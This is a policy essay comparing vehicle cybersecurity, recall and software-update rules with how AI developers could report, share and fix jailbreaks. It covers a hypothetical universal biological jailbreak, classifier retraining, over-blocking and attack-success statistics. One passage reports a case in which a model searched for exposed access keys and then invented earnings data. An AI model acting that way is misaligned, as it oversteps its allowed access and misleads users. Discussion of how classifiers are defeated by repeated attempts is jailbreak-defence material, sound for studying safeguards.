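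In the United States, section 2(d) of the executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a vulnerability clearinghouse, a central point for collecting and sharing information about flaws. It would help with jailbreaks only if it accepted flaws in a model's behaviour as well as in software, and existing systems for software flaws often exclude jailbreaks. Security teams identify software flaws by CVE numbers, which let companies confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its policy for assigning these numbers. If jailbreaks have no common identifier, two developers could each work on the same one for weeks without realising that the other is doing so.

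OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers flaws the company finds in other vendors' software. A manager coordinates the disclosures and keeps records, and staff prefer private channels, such as the vendor's security email address, to public bug trackers. A developer could use much the same procedure to warn a competitor about a jailbreak that works on the competitor's model.

### Deadlines for telling an authority

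Reporting to authorities is less optional, but the deadlines range from 24 hours to a year. The events that trigger these deadlines vary even more. Some rules require a report when a product is dangerous, and others only after it has caused harm.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defect reports | Carmaker to NHTSA | The maker determines that a safety defect exists | Five working days |
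| UN Regulation No. 155 | Carmaker to its approval authority | None; the report is periodic | At least once a year |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Maker of a product with digital elements to a national cyber response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability, or a severe security incident occurs | Early warning in 24 hours and fuller notice in 72; final report 14 days after a fix is available, or a month after the fuller notice of an incident |
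| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU code of practice | Developer that signed the code to the AI Office | A serious incident involving the model | Two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
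| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developer to the new state office | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred |
| OpenAI's voluntary targets | OpenAI to the public | A case of model misalignment that OpenAI chooses to disclose | Six business days if ready, 12 after a minor investigation, longer for complex cases |

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began in September 2026. They require the maker of an internet-connected doorbell, for example, to warn the authorities within a day if criminals are exploiting a flaw in it. Type-approved cars are exempt because they have their own rules. UN Regulation No. 155 gives carmakers no deadline shorter than a year, though EU vehicle law separately requires them to tell authorities immediately about a vehicle that presents a serious risk. A flaw that exposes drivers' locations but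 doesn't endanger anyone physically might still wait for the annual report.

The American deadline starts only when the maker determines that a defect exists, so a maker can gain time by taking longer to decide. Politicians criticised Fiat Chrysler for not reporting the Jeep flaw sooner, according to Autoblog. NHTSA can argue that a maker should have recognised a defect earlier, but usually only after the fact. Deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of an event, as the EU code's do, leave less room for such delay.

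OpenAI's targets date from September 2026, when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports on its models' behaviour. Misalignment means that a model pursues something other than what its developer or user intended. In one of the six cases, a model searched for exposed access keys and then invented earnings data it could not find. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a case and appeal to senior leadership if colleagues decide against publishing it. OpenAI can still delay details for security or legal reasons.

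OpenAI presented its disclosure framework as a voluntary step in the absence of an industry standard. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that OpenAI had already signed the EU code, which has deadlines. The framework and the code overlap only partly, since a model can behave in a worrying way without causing a serious incident.

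### A universal biological jailbreak that has harmed nobody

Suppose a researcher sends a developer a universal jailbreak that gets the developer's hosted model to give detailed help with biological weapons. Staff reproduce it the same day. Usage records show no sign that anyone else has used it, and no harm has occurred. Would the developer have to tell an authority?

This example would not count as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53, which recognises four kinds. Three require actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In this example a person deceived the model, so the fourth kind does not fit either.

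New York's amended RAISE Act, which is close to California's law, probably does not require developers to report a universal biological jailbreak. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It also covered a critical failure of technical controls that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and such a jailbreak could well have qualified.

**The EU code of practice probably requires an updated model report, but not an incident report.** A serious incident must involve a harmful result or a serious cybersecurity breach, and a researcher's successful prompt is neither. However, a developer that signed the code must update its report on a model if it has reason to believe its case for the model's safety no longer holds. If that case relied on safeguards that one prompt can defeat, the developer would have difficulty arguing that it still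 holds. The AI Office would then learn of the problem, though not necessarily within days.

The **EU Cyber Resilience Act** would not require the developer to notify authorities of a vulnerability that a researcher has only demonstrated. The Act probably doesn't cover a model that people use through a website. Even for products it does cover, the reporting duty applies to vulnerabilities that a malicious person has exploited, and a researcher's demonstration would not count.

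OpenAI's targets probably do not apply when a user tricks a model into answering, because the framework covers misalignment, which is a different problem. The framework is broader than the state laws in one respect, since it does not require harm. OpenAI could publish a report anyway.

Anthropic's voluntary promise to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks fits this case best, but it covers only that company's models.

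A carmaker in a similar position would have to report the vulnerability, because the American test of unreasonable risk does not require an injury. When NHTSA opened a query into the Jeep recall, the only incident it had recorded was a public demonstration by security experts. Under the state AI laws, the developer in the example would have to report the jailbreak only after someone had used it to cause a disaster, which would be too late to warn other developers.

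The Frontier Model Forum argues that sharing information about near-misses should stay voluntary. It says that broad reporting duties would overwhelm authorities with minor reports, and that companies would share less with each other if doing so could trigger a legal duty. It also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have already found the cause.

These are good arguments against reporting every jailbreak, but they are weaker against a narrow duty to report. A law could require a confidential report only when staff have reproduced a universal jailbreak that gives serious help with weapons capable of mass casualties. It could also let developers combine jailbreaks that exploit the same weakness into one report. The Cyber Resilience Act addresses the problem of haste by requiring a short warning first and the analysis later. The Forum's members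 would be subject to any new duty, which gives them a reason to prefer voluntary sharing.

### Warning others without spreading the method

The more people who receive a working jailbreak, the more likely someone is to leak it. One careless employee could expose every model the jailbreak works on, including models whose developers have not finished their fixes. A central store of unfixed jailbreaks would also attract thieves. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and FLARE-AI does not keep the reports it sends.

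The danger is greater for a biological jailbreak than for PerfektBlue. An attacker with the Bluetooth exploit would still have had to get near each car and pair with it, while anyone with an account could use a leaked prompt from anywhere.

But telling too few people also causes problems, as the fourth carmaker learned in June 2025. A developer that has not heard about a jailbreak cannot search its records for people who are already using it. Keeping the method secret protects that developer's model only until an attacker finds the same method independently.

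Companies can reduce the risk of leaks by telling recipients in stages. Security teams already label sensitive information with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colours that show how far a recipient may pass it on. For the jailbreak in the example, the stages might be:

1. Within a day, the developer tells the other frontier developers and a designated government body that a universal biological jailbreak exists, which model it defeated and whether it seems likely to work on others. The notice does not describe the method.
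2. Each developer names one or two people who can receive the method securely. They get the prompt but not the dangerous answers, and test it with questions that their safeguards should block but whose answers would do little harm.
3. Businesses that build on an affected model learn what to watch for and whether they need to do anything. Most of them do not need the prompt.
4. Everyone else hears about it when the developer and the finder publish.

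If the first notice leaked, it could encourage attackers, who would learn that a search is likely to succeed, though it would save them much less work than the prompt would. Staging also doesn't entirely remove the need to send the method, because a developer that knows only that a jailbreak exists has little to test or fix. The sender should therefore try the prompt on the other models first, where it is allowed to, and immediately send the method to any developer whose model it jailbreaks.

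Each recipient should confirm that the right person has the notice, and the sender should keep contacting the recipient until it does. In the PerfektBlue case, the fourth carmaker still had no patch nine months after the supplier sent it out.

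## Making and delivering the fix

Once the right people know about a flaw, somebody has to repair it and get the repair to every affected car or user. Carmakers have a separate regulation for software updates, UN Regulation No. 156. It governs how a maker prepares, records and installs an update after deciding to make one, but it doesn't require makers to patch anything, over the air or otherwise.

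The duty to respond comes from Regulation No. 155 and from recall law. A maker can often meet it by updating the car over a cable in a workshop, and sometimes by changing its own servers without changing the car's software. An AI law that copied only Regulation No. 156 would require developers to document their updates well, but would not require them to make any.

### The update management system, step by step

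Regulation No. 156 entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to its Spanish edition, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021). In the English copy in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, it covers vehicles "that permit software updates", so it applies to updates by cable as well as wireless ones. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, it has applied in the EU since July 2022 to new vehicle types whose makers send out updates that affect approved characteristics, and since July 2024 to new types generally.

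As with cybersecurity, the authority first examines the company, which needs a certificate for its software update management system (SUMS). The certificate is valid for up to three years. If it expires, existing vehicle approvals stay valid, whereas the expiry of a cybersecurity certificate can put them at risk.

To patch a flaw in the brake control unit, for example, a vehicle maker has to take the patch through roughly seven steps in its software update management system (SUMS).

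1. Identify the target vehicles. Two cars of the same model and year may contain units from different suppliers, so the model name is not enough.
2. Check compatibility. Before release, staff compare the patch with the last known hardware and software of the target cars. They also identify other systems that depend on the brake unit.
3. Assess the effect on the approval. Staff record whether the patch changes an approved system, adds or disables functions, or makes earlier test results out of date. A patch that altered the braking force might do all three.
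4. Record the software versions. The maker keeps a register of the approved software before and after the update, with checksums or similar data that reveal any alteration.
5. Protect the update. The maker must reasonably prevent anyone from tampering with the package or the system that delivers it. In practice the car usually checks a digital signature before it installs anything.
6. Inform the user. For an over-the-air update, the user must be able to learn its purpose, what it changes, how long it takes and which functions will be unavailable. Afterwards the user must be able to find out whether it worked.
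7. Keep the car safe if installation fails. The car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state, and it must have enough power for either. If an update is unsafe while driving, the maker has to ensure that nobody can drive the car during installation.

The maker also has to document every update, including the reason for it, whether the maker asked an authority to approve it, and confirmation that it passed its tests. An investigator could use these records years later to find out which cars had which software on the day of an attack.

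The sixth step gives the user information but no veto. This suits security patches, because an owner who refuses one may endanger other people.

### Numbers that identify approved software

The version register uses an identifier called the RXSWIN, short for Regulation X Software Identification Number. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so a car could have one identifier for its steering software and another for its brakes. An inspector can read each identifier through the car's standard diagnostic socket and compare it with the maker's records.

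An RXSWIN changes only when new software leads to a new or extended approval. A patch for the entertainment screen would normally not change any RXSWIN, even if it fixed the vulnerability attackers had used to get in. An inspector can therefore use the number to check whether a car matches its approval, but not to confirm that it has the latest security fix.

The original Regulation made the RXSWIN optional. In November 2025, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted 42 to 0 to adopt new provisions on it, called the 01 series of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under a later interpretation document, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025), a maker updating registered cars needs an RXSWIN for every approval it assesses during the update, unless it plans no software updates for the system concerned. Certificates must also name the series they were issued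 under, because a maker may have to change its management system to meet the new provisions (*UN R156*, 2025).

These details stem from a problem that type approval did not originally have. An approval describes a car as it leaves the factory, but a patch can change the car five years later, when the maker no longer owns it. A proposal from May 2026 would let makers obtain approvals that distinguish the software of registered cars from that of new ones. It covers the rules on brakes, steering and about a dozen other subjects.

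AI developers change products after release far more often than carmakers do. A June evaluation may cover a different combination of model and classifiers from the one people use in September, even if the product's name hasn't changed.

### Why China wants to see the update first

China also controls individual updates. Two government bodies issued a notice in February 2025 that divides over-the-air updates into four groups, as the law firm CMS explained in *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*:

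- If an update leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged, the maker files a record and can then proceed.
- If it changes those parameters, the maker also needs a permit.
- Updates to autonomous driving functions need a permit under the rules for admitting vehicles to the market.
- Updates that repair a defect must follow recall law, and the maker must immediately stop producing and selling the defective cars.

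The notice also requires the user's confirmation before any update. A further draft in August 2025 would have barred updates without prior filing, according to *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control* (Ge, 2025).

Treating a software update as a recall is meant to stop makers from using unannounced updates to conceal defects or avoid liability. In September 2025, Xiaomi sent an update to 116,887 of its SU7 electric cars because their highway driver assistance could give too little warning in extreme situations. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the regulator treated the update as a recall even though it was delivered wirelessly.

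Concealment would be even easier for an AI developer, which can change a classifier on its own servers overnight without anyone outside learning that a serious jailbreak had worked the day before. A required filing would leave evidence of the jailbreak. But if the developer needed a permit, a dangerous jailbreak would keep working until an official approved the fix. Requiring the user's confirmation would be even worse for a hosted model, since a user who wanted to misuse the model could refuse the fix.

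### Four car flaws and their fixes

General Motors took almost five years to fix a flaw in OnStar, the unit that connects its cars to the company's assistance service. In spring 2010, researchers from two American universities told GM and NHTSA that they could take over a 2009 Chevrolet Impala by phone, as WIRED reported in 2015. They called the OnStar unit and played a sound file that exploited a fault in its memory handling. This gave them access to the car's internal network, through which they could control nearly everything except the steering.

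GM first tried to block the attack from outside the car. In 2011 Verizon, whose mobile network OnStar used, stopped OnStar units from connecting to servers GM had not approved. The researchers found that the block failed about once every 10 or 12 restarts, for reasons they never fully understood. GM adjusted the block, but the researchers broke into the Impala again for television programmes in 2012 and late 2014.

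Between November 2014 and early 2015, GM finally sent new software to millions of cars over the mobile network. The researchers had believed only a dealer could update these units. GM's head of product cybersecurity, Jeff Massimilla, admitted that the system was "not necessarily designed" for remote updates and that the company was not well organised to deal with the problem in 2010. In July 2015 GM fixed a flaw in its OnStar phone app in two days, though an app is much easier to replace than software in an old car.

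Fiat Chrysler moved faster with the Jeep Cherokee that year. Miller and Valasek had broken in through the touchscreen system, then cut the transmission and later the brakes, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*. The company released a patch before the researchers published their work, and recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days of the publicity. But owners had to go to a dealer or install the patch themselves, using USB sticks the company mailed to them. Sprint, the mobile network the cars used, also blocked the route the researchers had taken, which helped owners who never installed the patch.

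Mailing owners an update on a USB stick has its own risk, because they can't easily tell the manufacturer's stick from an attacker's. The duty to protect the update's integrity therefore matters even when the update isn't delivered over the air.

BMW had a simpler repair to make in early 2015. Its ConnectedDrive service had sent some messages between cars and servers without proper encryption, so a nearby attacker could imitate the server and unlock the doors. BMW reportedly fixed about 2.2 million cars remotely by encrypting the connection.

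In 2016 Tesla reportedly took about ten days to release an over-the-air fix after Chinese researchers showed they could apply a Model S's brakes remotely. Some owners will have installed the fix later.

Ranking the four companies on these figures would be unfair, because encrypting a connection is a much smaller job than rewriting software on a unit that was never meant to receive new software. The important difference is that BMW and Tesla could already update their cars remotely when the reports arrived, while GM had to invent a way to do so as the flaw stayed open. One researcher estimated that at least two million cars had the vulnerable OnStar unit. At that minimum, the wait until November 2014 left cars exposed to a known flaw for a combined total of more than 3 billion days, less any exposure the network blocks prevented.

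### How much exposure a fast update prevents

The same measure, car-days without protection, can be used to compare a workshop campaign with a remote update, for example across one million vulnerable cars in the year after a patch is ready.

A workshop campaign reaches half the cars at a steady rate over 365 days. The number of unprotected cars falls from 1,000,000 to 500,000, an average of 750,000, which gives about 274 million car-days of exposure.

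A remote update reaches 90% of the one million cars in 14 days and then stalls. An average of 550,000 cars are exposed during those two weeks, which adds up to 7.7 million car-days. The remaining 100,000 cars stay exposed for 351 more days and add 35.1 million car-days, for a total of about 43 million.

| Delivery to one million cars | Cars protected after a year | Car-days without protection |
|---|---|---|
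| Workshop campaign at a steady rate | 50% | 274 million |
| Remote update, complete in 14 days | 90% | 43 million |
| Remote update, complete in one day | 90% | 37 million |
| Remote update, complete in 14 days | 95% | 25 million |

Cars that never get the update account for most of the exposure after a remote release. Finishing the rollout in one day instead of 14 prevents only 6 million car-days of exposure, while reaching another 5% of the cars prevents 18 million. A maker with a working remote system should therefore focus on finding out why some cars aren't updating. They may be parked underground, or their owners may have let a data subscription lapse.

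A remote update that took eight months to prepare would still result in slightly fewer exposed car-days over the year than a workshop campaign that began at once. That would be a poor reason to wait, though, because all million cars would be open to attack during those eight months.

The sum's main weakness is that it counts every day as equally dangerous. If criminals learned the method on day 21, the earlier days would not have mattered, but about 97% of the cars in the workshop campaign would still be vulnerable, compared with 10% after the remote update. In a real campaign, workshops may also repair more cars in the first months than later, which would lower the 274 million somewhat.

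### Fixing a model that the developer hosts

Delivering the fix is the easy part for a hosted model, because a new classifier on the servers can protect every user at once. Hosted models have almost no equivalent of the 100,000 cars that never update.

Making the fix takes longer. Anthropic has described two updates to Fable 5's classifiers. In June 2026 it had to block more, after the Amazon researchers' report on software vulnerabilities. In August it wanted to block less, because the biology classifier was stopping too many harmless questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the fuller account of the method. With the usual first and last steps added, the process looks like this:

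1. Collect examples. Staff gather the reported prompt, variants of it, and harmless requests that resemble it.
2. Revise the rules. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", a set of rules that separates allowed content from blocked content, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment.
3. Retrain the classifier. Staff produce new training data from the revised rules and train the classifier on them.
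4. Test it. They check that the new version still blocks harmful requests and lets more harmless ones through.
5. Deploy it. The developer replaces the old classifier for everyone.
6. Retrain the model. At a later date, the developer can teach the model itself to refuse, so that less depends on the classifier.

The biology update took several weeks. The cyber update took less than three weeks, and the export controls kept the model offline throughout, so nobody could use the jailbreak during that time. A developer that kept its model online would need a temporary measure, such as blocking the exact prompt, suspending accounts that had used it, or sending a whole category of requests to a weaker model.

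A classifier is similar to the block on GM's mobile network. It sits between the attacker and the weakness and protects everyone at once, but it does not remove the weakness. Verizon's block failed in roughly one restart out of ten. Anthropic's new classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic said that what the model might reveal in the rest was not detailed enough to help an attacker. Whether such a block withstands new variants of an attack has to be tested separately.

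Retraining the model is closer to GM's eventual software update. It addresses the weakness itself, but it takes more work and can change how the model behaves on tasks unrelated to the jailbreak. For most reports, the developer would be right to start with the classifier.

### The safety margin and the people it blocks

The safety margin exists because classifiers make mistakes. If the developer drew the boundary exactly where harm begins, any small error would let something dangerous through, so the developer draws it to block some harmless content as well.

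A minor jailbreak unlocks only the mild requests just behind that boundary. Anthropic puts much of its "low-risk dual use" category there, including scanning publicly accessible systems and finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find.

Widening the margin is therefore a tempting quick fix, and its price is over-blocking. Suppose a model receives a million coding requests a day, and 100 of them come from attackers. A wider margin raises the share of attackers' requests blocked from 95% to 99%, and the share of harmless requests blocked from 1% to 3%. The developer has stopped four more harmful requests a day and blocked about 20,000 more harmless ones. (These figures are invented, but harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones on any general-purpose model, so the imbalance is real.)

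Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm the four requests could enable. It might well be worthwhile for requests for help with a biological weapon, but it plainly isn't for a routine SQL injection, especially since some of the people blocked would be defenders repairing their own software.

Fable 5 has been an extreme case. Anthropic launched it with almost all biology queries blocked, arguing that the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. In a small self-published test, seconds0 gave Fable 5 a set of 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions, and the classifier blocked 43 of them. It blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology but only 11 of the 15 on virology, though virology surely warrants more blocking. Questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics all got through. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to give reliable rates, but the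 pattern fits Anthropic's description.

The August update reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. So over-blocking depends partly on how well staff have trained the classifier, and better training data can reduce it without moving the boundary for dangerous requests. Anthropic checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful content and on dual-use research, but didn't report how many such requests the classifier missed before and after the update. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from a more lenient one.

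The June announcement had the opposite gap. Anthropic published the share of attempts that the new cyber classifier blocked, but said only that harmless coding and debugging requests would trigger it "more often". A business deciding whether to rely on the model for debugging would need the false-alarm rate more than the block rate.

Car fixes can also take something away from users, for example when a maker switches off remote unlocking until it has repaired a portal. But drivers lost nothing when BMW encrypted their cars' connection. A new classifier usually makes an AI model less useful to some people, most of whom don't know that a jailbreak report was the cause.

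### Downloaded copies that nobody can recall

None of this works for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The developer can't make anyone install a safer version, and often can't complete the first step of the SUMS because it has no list of who holds a copy. A classifier helps only if the person running the model chooses to run the classifier too, and anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

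Reaching more users isn't enough to prevent misuse of an AI model, because people who intend to misuse it have every reason to refuse the safer version. If 99% of users adopted that version, the remaining 1% could include everyone the developer was worried about. Coverage mattered more than speed in the exposure sum for cars, but drivers want the patch because they are the likely victims of an attack.

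An updated release is still worth making. A company that runs an open-weight model as a public chatbot wants to keep strangers from jailbreaking it, so it will probably welcome the new version, as a driver would welcome a fix to their car. Websites that distribute models can make the safer version the default download, and cloud companies can replace the copies they host for customers. A developer could also ask large users to register for security notices, which would give it at least a partial list of recipients.

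These measures protect people who deploy the model in good faith. The developer's last effective chance to limit deliberate misuse comes before release, when it can still test what the model would do without safeguards and decide whether to publish the weights. Regulation No. 156 offers no guidance for that stage because it assumes that an update can reach the product.

### Update duties that AI developers could adopt

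Four of the SUMS duties would suit developers of hosted models: version records, impact assessment, notices to users and rollback. Some would slow a fix much more than others.

Version records would cost almost nothing once the software to keep them existed. The developer would log which model, classifier and settings handled each request, and when each version went into service. If a finder reported that a prompt had worked on Tuesday, staff could test it against Tuesday's version instead of closing the report because it failed on Thursday's. Businesses could use an identifier like the RXSWIN to see when safety-relevant behaviour had changed. It should change with every safeguard update, or it would miss some of them, as the car version does.

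The records also need to cover every place the model runs. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, before the company had restored access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. A fix could also reach these services at different times.

An impact assessment would take longer. Before deployment, staff would run the old and new classifiers on the same sample of ordinary requests and record, by subject, which harmless requests only the new one blocked. This might take hours if the sample were prepared in advance, or days if it weren't. For a universal jailbreak that people were already using, the developer should be able to deploy first and complete the assessment within, say, a week. For anything less urgent, the delay is worth accepting because the assessment would catch mistakes such as blocking high-school biology questions.

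Vehicle regulation's approach to telling users about changes is harder to copy directly. A car's user can learn about an update before installation, but advance notice of a classifier change would give attackers a reason to act before it took effect. Even a later notice can help them. Anthropic dropped a set of invisible safeguards after complaints, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*. The company had found that hidden safeguards could be narrower and quicker to release, and it expected visible ones to block more harmless work because they are easier to get around, but it still called secrecy "the wrong tradeoff". A reasonable rule would be to publish a notice soon after deployment that names the kinds of work affected and explains how to appeal against a block, without revealing how the classifier recognises that work.

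Rollback needs the most adaptation. Restoring the previous version is usually safe for the time being when a car's update fails, but restoring the old classifier when a new one malfunctions brings the jailbreak back. Regulation No. 156 also allows the vehicle to be put into a safe state instead, which suits AI models better. The developer could send affected requests to a less capable model, as Fable 5 already does with requests it blocks, until staff have repaired the classifier. Preparing this fallback in advance would hardly delay a fix and might speed it up, since staff can release a classifier sooner if they know a mistake won't leave the model unprotected or offline.

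## Checking that the fix works and keeps working

In February 2023, Hyundai and Kia began offering American owners free software to stop a wave of car thefts. In December 2025, they agreed to fit a metal part to many of the same cars, including cars that already had the software. Insurance data from the years in between let outsiders measure how well the software worked. Outsiders seldom have comparable data on a jailbreak fix, and such a fix is also harder to test.

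### The Hyundai and Kia thefts

An immobiliser stops a car's engine from starting unless the right key is present. In the 2015 model year, immobilisers were standard on 26% of Hyundai's and Kia's American model series, compared with 96% of other makers', according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025). The same Hyundai and Kia models had immobilisers in Canada and Europe, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025). In the American versions, a thief who forced open the steering column could drive away within a couple of minutes, without a key or any technical skill.

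Videos of the method spread on TikTok from July 2021. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025) blamed them for the rise in thefts of Hyundais and Kias in Minneapolis and Saint Paul, from 384 in 2021 to 3,293 in 2022. But *Hyundai & Kia Thefts Were Not Just for Kia Boys* (Walford, 2026) describes a study of Los Angeles police records in which thefts of the Hyundai Sonata began climbing in February 2021. National searches for "Kia Boys", the thieves' nickname, rose only afterwards. The researchers think the method spread in that city mostly by word of mouth, though they could not rule out some influence from social media.

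The free software was for about 3.8 million Hyundais and 4.5 million Kias, according to NHTSA's *Hyundai and Kia Launch Service Campaign to Prevent Theft*, which linked the thefts to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths. With the software, a car starts only if the key is in the ignition, and its alarm sounds for a minute instead of 30 seconds. But the protection works only if the driver locks the car with the key fob, and many people use the switch on the door instead, according to IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024). Some cars could not take the software because they had no alarm.

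Eighteen attorneys general asked NHTSA in April 2023 to order a recall, and in June it declined. *The Hyundai Kia Theft Mayhem Continues; SRS Keeps NHTSA Apprised*, by the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies, quotes NHTSA's letter refusing the recall. NHTSA wrote that the federal theft standard does not require an immobiliser, and that the standard's test does not cover criminals who break open the steering column. It attributed the danger to unauthorised people driving unsafely after "significant destructive actions" to the car. Safety Research & Strategies, which had petitioned for a stricter test, considers the existing one almost impossible to fail, because the tester just sits in the car without a key and tries to start it.

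The companies therefore ran a voluntary campaign, which didn't carry a recall's legal duty to notify owners. One Minnesota owner said in KARE 11's *Feds decline Kia, Hyundai recall despite wave of deadly thefts*, "A recall, they have to tell everybody." Thieves had tried to steal her car again even though it had the new software and a steering wheel lock. NHTSA's reasoning would also excuse most jailbreaks, which do harm only after somebody has deliberately defeated a safeguard.

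The states eventually obtained a stronger fix through consumer law. They alleged that thieves could bypass the software and often did. In the December 2025 settlement, Hyundai and Kia agreed to offer owners of all eligible cars a free reinforced sleeve for the ignition cylinder, and to put immobilisers in every future car they sell in the United States. The companies estimated that the sleeves could cost more than $500 million. *Hyundai, Kia to Address Theft Vulnerability by Upgrading 4 Million Vehicles* (Cars.com) reported that the companies had previously offered a hardware fix for only about 600,000 vehicles. Owners have one year from the date of their notice to get the sleeve, so many will lose the chance in early 2027. *Kia And Hyundai's Theft Mess Could Turn Into A $1B Legal Pileup* (Leong, 2026) reported that a federal appeals court revived other litigation over the thefts in September.

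### What the insurance data measured

Checking whether a fix has worked means measuring its effect on each patched car, the share of cars that have it, and the harm that remains.

To estimate the effect per car, the Highway Loss Data Institute got lists from Hyundai and Kia showing which cars were eligible for the software and which had it. It matched these with insurance claims from 2023 and 2024 and adjusted for model, state, traffic density, driver's age and other factors. Theft claims were 46% less frequent for patched cars than for unpatched ones, and thefts of the whole car were 52% less frequent. Vandalism claims were 50% more frequent, probably because thieves broke in before discovering that the car would not start.

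These figures may overstate the software's effect somewhat. An owner who goes to a dealer for the software may also park more carefully, and the institute could not adjust for that. Its first analysis, which ended in December 2023, found larger reductions of 53% and 64%. The difference between patched and unpatched cars later narrowed because thefts of unpatched cars fell too.

Estimates of the share of vulnerable cars that were patched differ by source. Hyundai said that 68% of its vulnerable cars had the update, according to Insurance Journal's *Hyundai, Kia's Anti-Theft Measures Fuel Steep Dip in US Vehicle Thefts* (2025). The institute found 41% for Hyundai and 40% for Kia at the end of 2024, but its lists may have included cars that had been scrapped. When it counted only cars insured that December, Hyundai's share was between 42% and 73% in every state. A company that reports a completion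 rate should also say what it counted.

In December 2024, the eligible cars still had 10 or 11 theft claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years. That was about 70% below the mid-2023 peak, but the average for all makes was under three.

The software alone cannot explain a 70% fall. If it prevented 46% of thefts on 68% of the cars and changed nothing else, total thefts would have dropped by only 31%. The institute suggests that thieves also began to avoid unpatched cars because they had heard about the update. The fashion for stealing these cars may also have passed, and stolen parts were worth less once supply shortages eased. A company that measured only total thefts would have overestimated the effect of its fix.

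Hyundais and Kias' share of American vehicle thefts has kept falling, from 21% in 2023 to 14% in 2025, Automotive Addicts reported. But the Los Angeles researchers expect thefts of vulnerable Sonatas to stay above normal until about 2042, according to Walford. They based this partly on old Honda Civics and Toyota Camrys, which thieves kept targeting for 20 to 30 years after newer ones got anti-theft chips.

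For a jailbreak, the effect per patched unit is how much less often the technique works after the fix. The share patched is usually close to 100% for a hosted model. Remaining harm is much harder to measure because somebody who gets weapons instructions from a model has no reason to report it, whereas the owner of a stolen car files an insurance claim. The developer can search its usage records, but its monitoring may miss the same conversations that its classifiers missed.

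### Why blocking 99% of attempts may not be enough

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but a fix may remove a weakness or only make it less likely to be exploited. When BMW encrypted the connection between its cars and servers, an engineer could inspect the traffic to confirm that no unencrypted messages remained. A safety classifier leaves the weakness in place, and no test can cover the unlimited ways to word a dangerous request. The Hyundai and Kia software was more like a classifier, since it made theft less likely but not impossible.

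Anthropic's updated cyber classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. Whether that is enough depends on how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 99% blocked, *p* is 0.01, and an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

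| Share of attempts blocked | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, means an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. One success may not be enough for a serious attack, but it may be enough if the attacker only wanted a single working exploit.

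Real attempts are not independent, so the table can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. A classifier that has blocked a prompt once will probably block it again, so sending the same prompt 100 times gives the attacker far fewer than 100 independent chances. An attacker who changes the prompt after every refusal may learn what gets through, which improves the odds of later attempts. The developer may also close the account after the twentieth try.

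An average attack success rate can be misleading. In a public contest run by Gray Swan in November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. If every message had had that same independent chance, anyone who sent 200 would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, yet only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, ever succeeded. Many of the others may have given up after a few messages, which would explain part of the difference. But those who succeeded did so 133 times each on average, so skill and the reuse of working techniques probably mattered a great deal. A skilled attacker's chance per message may be far above 2.8%.

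### How many failed attempts a claim needs

If a developer tries a jailbreak 20 times on the repaired model and gets 20 refusals, the jailbreak could still work up to about 15% of the time. This estimate uses a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

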